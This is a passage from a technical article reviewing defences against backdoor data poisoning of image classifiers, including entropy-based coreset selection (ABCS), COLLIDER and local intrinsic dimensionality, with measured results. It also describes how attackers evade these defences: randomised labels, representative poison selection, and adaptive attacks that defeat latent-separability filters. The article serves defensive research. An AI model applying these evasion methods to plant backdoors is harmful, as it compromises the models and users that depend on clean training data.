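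The size of the coreset may matter too. Coresets elsewhere in the paper typically hold 30% to 50% of the data. By the time k-center greedy has chosen 20,000 of 50,000 images, its covering radius may be smaller than the diameter of even a fairly tight cluster, in which case it starts choosing more of the cluster's members. So a developer can't rely on coverage to keep out a common backdoor, but the same method might have worked with a smaller coreset in a space where the poison clusters.

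### Keeping the images a model finds hard

Zhao and Wressnegger's own defence is anti-backdoor coreset selection (ABCS). It keeps the images that a model stays unsure about during training, wherever they lie in an embedding. The measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H(x) = −Σ_c p(c|x) · ln p(c|x)

Here p(c|x) is the probability that the model gives to class c for image x. Suppose there are ten classes, and the model favours one and splits the remaining probability evenly among the others. The entropy is 0.08 if the favoured class gets 99% and 1.79 if it gets 50%. The maximum is 2.30, when all ten classes are equally likely.

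Cumulative entropy averages this over T passes through the data, after rescaling each pass so that the lowest entropy becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

CENT(x) = (1/T) · Σ_t (H_t(x) − min_t) / (max_t − min_t)

Averaging matters because a single measurement is unreliable. Towards the end of training, the model is confident about nearly everything, so the gap between poisoned and clean images closes. When the researchers selected images by their entropy at a single pass, some coresets contained little poison, but most contained a lot. Averaging over many passes brought the poisoned share close to zero in the Blend test. However, an uncertainty score that uses only the model's highest probability still let in a lot of poison after averaging.

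ABCS has three phases:

1. Train a model on the whole poisoned dataset for 10 passes. Use the average entropy of the images it classifies correctly as a cut-off, and count the images above it to decide how many to keep.
2. Train for 40 more passes. In each one, train on all the data, then briefly retrain on the most uncertain images with softened labels, and add every image's new entropy to its running score.
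3. Keep the images with the highest scores and train a new model on them from scratch.

The softened labels in the second phase stop the model from becoming confident about hard clean images. With ten classes and the default setting, the target for an image labelled "truck" is 19% truck and 9% for each of the other classes. This widens the gap between those images and the poisoned ones, which the model already fits easily. Softening the labels matters most for attacks that a model learns slowly, such as WaNet, which slightly warps each image instead of adding a visible pattern.

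### What the coresets contained

The researchers tested ABCS on eight attacks. Seven poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10, and the eighth, Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack, poisoned half of one class. Clean accuracy averaged 94.38%, compared with 94.41% with no defence, and the attack success rate averaged 1.84%. The table shows four of the attacks, with the counts of poisoned images calculated from the reported percentages.

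| Attack | Share of data kept | Poisoned images kept | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | 53.9% | about 0 | 94.6% | 0.8% |
| WaNet | 57.8% | about 60 | 94.1% | 0.9% |
| Low Frequency | 54.9% | about 50 | 94.1% | 3.0% |
| Adaptive Blend | 56.0% | about 150 | 94.4% | 5.7% |

Adaptive Blend had the highest success rate of the eight attacks. The best of five rival defences had an average attack success rate of 15.32%, but Adaptive Blend still succeeded against it 75.4% of the time. ABCS also took about as long as ordinary training, because the final model trains on only half the data.

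The 150 surviving poisoned images did surprisingly little harm, given that 32 were enough for 68.9% attack success in the earlier test with SimCLR features. This may be because ABCS keeps the poisoned images that the model was slowest to learn, which may have the weakest link between trigger and target. If so, the number of surviving poisoned images can be a misleading measure of harm when the filter's rule is related to how well each image works as poison.

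ABCS discards a lot of clean data. In the Blend test, only 2,500 of the roughly 23,000 images it removed were poisoned. In the slides for their conference talk, Zhao and Wressnegger argue that this imprecision makes the defence more robust, since it needs only a clean and informative subset and doesn't have to classify every image correctly. On an unpoisoned copy of CIFAR-10, the loss of data did not measurably reduce accuracy, which was 94.77% with ABCS and 94.64% without it. The share of images that ABCS keeps also adapts to the dataset. Under the Blend attack, it kept 33% of GTSRB, a set of German road signs, and 82% of Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set with fewer images per class.

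The entropy coresets cover the clean data well, even though the selection rule doesn't aim for coverage. In the features of a classifier trained on clean CIFAR-10, 95% of the clean images were within a cosine distance of about 0.011 of the nearest chosen image. The coresets differed most from the full data for cars, an easy class, and very little for cats, a hard one. However, the paper doesn't report the same distance for a random half of the data, which might cover it equally well. A trained classifier also already places images of the same class close together.

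### Why learning speed worked where coverage failed

Cumulative entropy and k-center greedy were tested against the same attack, on the same dataset and type of model, but they measure different things. K-center greedy uses an image's position, which depends on everything in the picture. Cumulative entropy reflects how quickly the model learns the link between trigger and label, which the poisoned images share even when they look nothing alike. With 2,500 poisoned images, the model soon becomes confident about all of them.

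A diversity filter and ABCS both act against repetition. The filter targets repeated content, while ABCS targets samples that teach the model the same thing, which is the repetition the attacker needs. However, ABCS requires training on the poison first, as does filtering in the poisoned model's own features.

Another defence that relies on training behaviour, described in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (Jin, Sun and Rinard, 2021), also did well. It divides the data into subsets so that training on one doesn't help the model with the others. Training on patched images doesn't help a model with ordinary ones, so the two end up in different subsets. Jin and colleagues report that attack success was below 1% in 134 of 165 tests, and that clean accuracy fell by 2% on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on GTSRB.

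Selecting samples by learning speed also has a weakness, because models learn scarce poison more slowly. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the lowest rate they tested, Zhao and Wressnegger found a smaller gap between poisoned and clean images early in training and slightly more poison in the coreset, although attack success stayed below 5%. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes a similar difficulty for a defence that diverts easily learned patterns into a separate branch of the network. At 1%, two simple backdoors were harder to distinguish from harmless patterns that a model also learns easily, and clean accuracy fell.

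### Attackers who know the rule

Zhao and Wressnegger also tested attackers who know how ABCS works. If the attacker poisons the images with the highest cumulative entropy, the attack success rate after the defence ranges from 1.3% to 11.7%, depending on the trigger. Mixing four kinds of trigger in one dataset slows learning but leaves the attack success rate at about 2% or less.

Giving some of the poisoned images random labels works better for the attacker because it makes the trigger less predictable, but it also weakens the backdoor. The ranges below cover seven attacks.

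| Poisoned images with random labels | Attack success, no defence | Attack success with ABCS |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.6–99.3% | 1.4–13.9% |
| 30% | 34.4–92.0% | 3.4–15.9% |
| 50% | 33.1–78.6% | 8.7–30.0% |

An attacker who accepts a weaker backdoor can thus get more of it past the defence. In the worst case, the attack succeeded 71% of the time without ABCS and 30% of the time with it, which may be enough for someone who can try the trigger repeatedly.

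In another test, the attacker first reduced CIFAR-10 to an informative half and then poisoned that half. ABCS kept about three quarters of the reduced set, and attack success was between 1.1% and 4.4%. Clean accuracy fell by 1.2 to 1.9 points because little of the remaining data was redundant. A developer who runs a diversity filter before ABCS might see a similar loss, since the filter would already have removed the most redundant images.

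Attackers can also design poison to be selected. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) tests this in active learning, where a rule chooses which images people should label, by attacking rules that, like ABCS, favour uncertain samples. The attack had little advantage over random selection when it had to transfer to a different model, because models disagree about which images are uncertain. The paper suggests that attackers may also be able to exploit diversity-based selection through distances in feature space, but doesn't test this. As one countermeasure, it proposes combining several selection rules or switching between them at random.

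### COLLIDER and local intrinsic dimensionality

An earlier defence, *COLLIDER*, selected coresets by geometry but favoured central samples over isolated ones. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2022) observed that early in training, poisoned images have scattered gradients, while those of clean images lie closer together. Their method therefore keeps images with central gradients, much as EPIC does. This difference fades after the first few passes, so they add a second signal, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which the outlier detector DAO also uses.

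LID measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a sample. Let F(r) be the probability that another sample lies within distance r. The LID is the limit of

r · F′(r) / F(r)

as r shrinks to zero. If F(r) grows in proportion to r^d, this equals d, so samples spread evenly over a flat sheet have an LID of 2. In practice, Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate it from the distances r₁ to r_k to a sample's k nearest neighbours:

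LID ≈ −1 / [(1/k) · Σᵢ ln(rᵢ/r_k)]

With k = 3, a sample whose neighbours are at distances 1, 2 and 4 has an estimated LID of 1.4, while a sample whose neighbours are at 3, 3.5 and 4 has an estimated LID of 7.1. A k-th-neighbour filter would treat the two samples the same, because both third neighbours are at distance 4. A high LID means that all the neighbours are at nearly the same distance, as they would be for a poisoned image some way outside a group of clean ones. Like SLOF and DAO, LID is a relative score, so it doesn't distinguish a tight cluster from a loose one.

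COLLIDER chooses a coreset S within each class that makes the following sum small:

Σᵢ min over j in S of [d_ij + λ · LID(x_j)]

Here d_ij is the distance between the gradients of images i and j, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The method selects a new coreset before every pass. It uses gradients alone for the first 30 to 50 passes, then adds LID and starts permanently deleting the images with the highest LID.

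The LID is computed from the features of the model being trained. Neighbours are taken from the same class and, to save time, only from within a random batch. As with the outlier scores for CLIP, using batches could make clustered poison look isolated. The main tests poisoned 10% of one class, so a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images would contain about 13 from that class, of which only one or two would be poisoned.

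The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, then attack success.

| Training method | Patch, changed labels (CIFAR-10) | Patch, correct labels (CIFAR-10) | Stripes, correct labels (SVHN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.2%, 100% | 92.5%, 100% | 95.8%, 77.4% |
| Spectral signatures | 92.1%, 1.2% | 92.2%, 0.5% | 95.4%, 77.3% |
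| Gradient coreset only | 84.9%, 74.9% | 83.9%, 7.8% | 92.3%, 24.3% |
| COLLIDER | 80.7%, 4.8% | 82.1%, 5.2% | 89.7%, 6.2% |

COLLIDER stopped most of each attack but lost 6 to 12 points of clean accuracy, partly because it kept only 30% of the images on CIFAR-10 and 40% on SVHN. Spectral signatures did much better on the two patch attacks but had no effect on the stripes. Dolatabadi and colleagues point out that the comparison is uneven, because spectral signatures requires training the model twice and COLLIDER trains it once. ABCS has since avoided most of this trade-off on CIFAR-10, with no more total training time than an undefended model.

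The gradient coreset's 74.9% averages five runs with a standard deviation of 34.6 points, so the attack must have failed in some runs and succeeded almost fully in others. Adding LID filtered out only slightly more of the poison but made a large difference to attack success.

COLLIDER treats poisoned images as badly fitted outliers, while ABCS treats them as the images that a model learns best. Different poisoning rates may explain this apparent contradiction. COLLIDER's tests poisoned about 1% of the whole dataset, while most of ABCS's poisoned 5%, and Zhao and Wressnegger found that models learn poison more slowly when there is less of it. Dolatabadi and colleagues measured unusually large gradients for poisoned images after three passes, when the model had perhaps not yet learned the trigger. Once the model has learned it, the poisoned images fit well and their gradients no longer stand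 out, which agrees with COLLIDER's use of LID to replace the gradient signal as it fades.

### Poison that covers the feature space

An attacker who can poison very few samples has a reason to avoid clusters even when no filter is in use. *Diversity Matters* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing which images to poison, at rates between 0.04% and 1%. Choosing near-identical images wasted some of the few samples the attacker could poison. The best results came from choosing images that together represented the whole dataset in a pretrained embedding.

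These images gave the highest attack success rate in all six combinations of three datasets and two triggers. The rate averaged 96.30%, and beat the strongest alternative in each combination by an average of 4.60 points. Clean accuracy hardly changed. The next table shows the test with a small patch and only 20 poisoned images in CIFAR-10.

| How the attacker chose the 20 images | Attack success |
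|---|---|
| At random | 81.2% |
| Strongest earlier method | 91.1% |
| To represent the whole dataset | 98.3% |
| By k-center greedy | about 51% |

A good mix of classes alone doesn't explain the advantage, since random images with the same number from each class did 11 points worse than the representative ones. The representative images also succeeded about 90% to 99% of the time when the researchers changed the victim's model, although the attacker had no access to that model.

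Poison chosen by k-center greedy was less effective here than poison chosen at random. Yang and colleagues suggest that the method wastes scarce poison on unusual images from sparse regions. This matters for defenders because farthest-first selection would take the most isolated poison into a coreset first, whereas the effective poison was among typical images.

Yang and colleagues did not test a diversity filter against this attack, but the geometry gives a fair idea of how one would perform. Each of the 20 poisoned images has only clean neighbours. If the trigger barely moves an image in the filter's embedding, a poisoned image is about as likely to survive as the clean images around it, so filtering would do no better than random removal. If the trigger moves the images into emptier regions, all 20 could survive.

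The experiment also lowers the number of surviving poisoned samples that a developer can consider safe. Earlier results on CIFAR-10 suggested that a few dozen poisoned images were dangerous. Here, the attack almost always succeeded with 20 well-chosen images, and it succeeded four times out of five with 20 random ones. ABCS has no published result at this poisoning rate. The lowest rate that Zhao and Wressnegger tried was 25 times higher.

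### Poison that mixes with clean data in the model's features

A developer could respond by filtering images by their features in the poisoned model, where the trigger might pull even varied images together. This works for many attacks but not all. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) first confirmed that six existing attacks on CIFAR-10 leave poisoned and clean images in visibly separate groups. They then built two attacks, Adaptive Blend and Adaptive Patch, designed to prevent this separation. Both attacks alter only the training data and need no control over how the victim trains.

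They measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares each image's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the other group. A score near 1 means the groups are far apart, and one near 0 means they overlap. The next table also shows how much poison four defences removed when the attacker planted 150 images with the target label. SCAn and SPECTRE are later methods that look for a separate group in the model's features, as spectral signatures and activation clustering do.

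| | Six existing attacks | Adaptive Blend | Adaptive Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette score | 0.26–0.47 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Removed by spectral signatures | 53.8–98.0% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Removed by activation clustering | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
| Removed by SCAn | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
| Removed by SPECTRE | 96.4–100% | 6.9% | 0% |

After each of the four defences, Adaptive Blend still succeeded at least 62% of the time and Adaptive Patch at least 93%. Clean accuracy stayed above 91%, so a developer would not have noticed the attacks in ordinary testing.

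Qi and colleagues didn't measure neighbour distances, but the low silhouette scores make it unlikely that the poisoned images form a tight, remote cluster. A diversity filter using these features would probably thin out poisoned and clean images alike. It is at a greater disadvantage than the four defences, which need the poisoned images to form only a separate group, not a dense one. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that every backdoor defence has to assume something about the data or the attack, and that an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

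Keeping poisoned images from forming a separate group makes the attack less effective. With no defence, Adaptive Blend succeeded 76.5% of the time, compared with 89.0% for ordinary Blend. The disguise also works only with a moderate amount of poison. When Qi and colleagues planted 1,000 images instead of 150, the attacks became much easier to detect because the model inevitably learned a strong signal for the trigger. Zhao and Wressnegger tested ABCS against Adaptive Blend with 2,500 poisoned images, well past the point where the attack starts to lose its disguise, so their result of 5.7% may understate how well a smaller attack would do.

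A filter that catches only clusters can therefore still limit how much poison an attacker can plant unnoticed, if large amounts of poison cluster in the space where the filter works. On CIFAR-10, that limit alone gives little protection. Adaptive Patch succeeded 97.5% of the time with only 150 images that had the target label, and 20 representative images did as well in Yang and colleagues' test.
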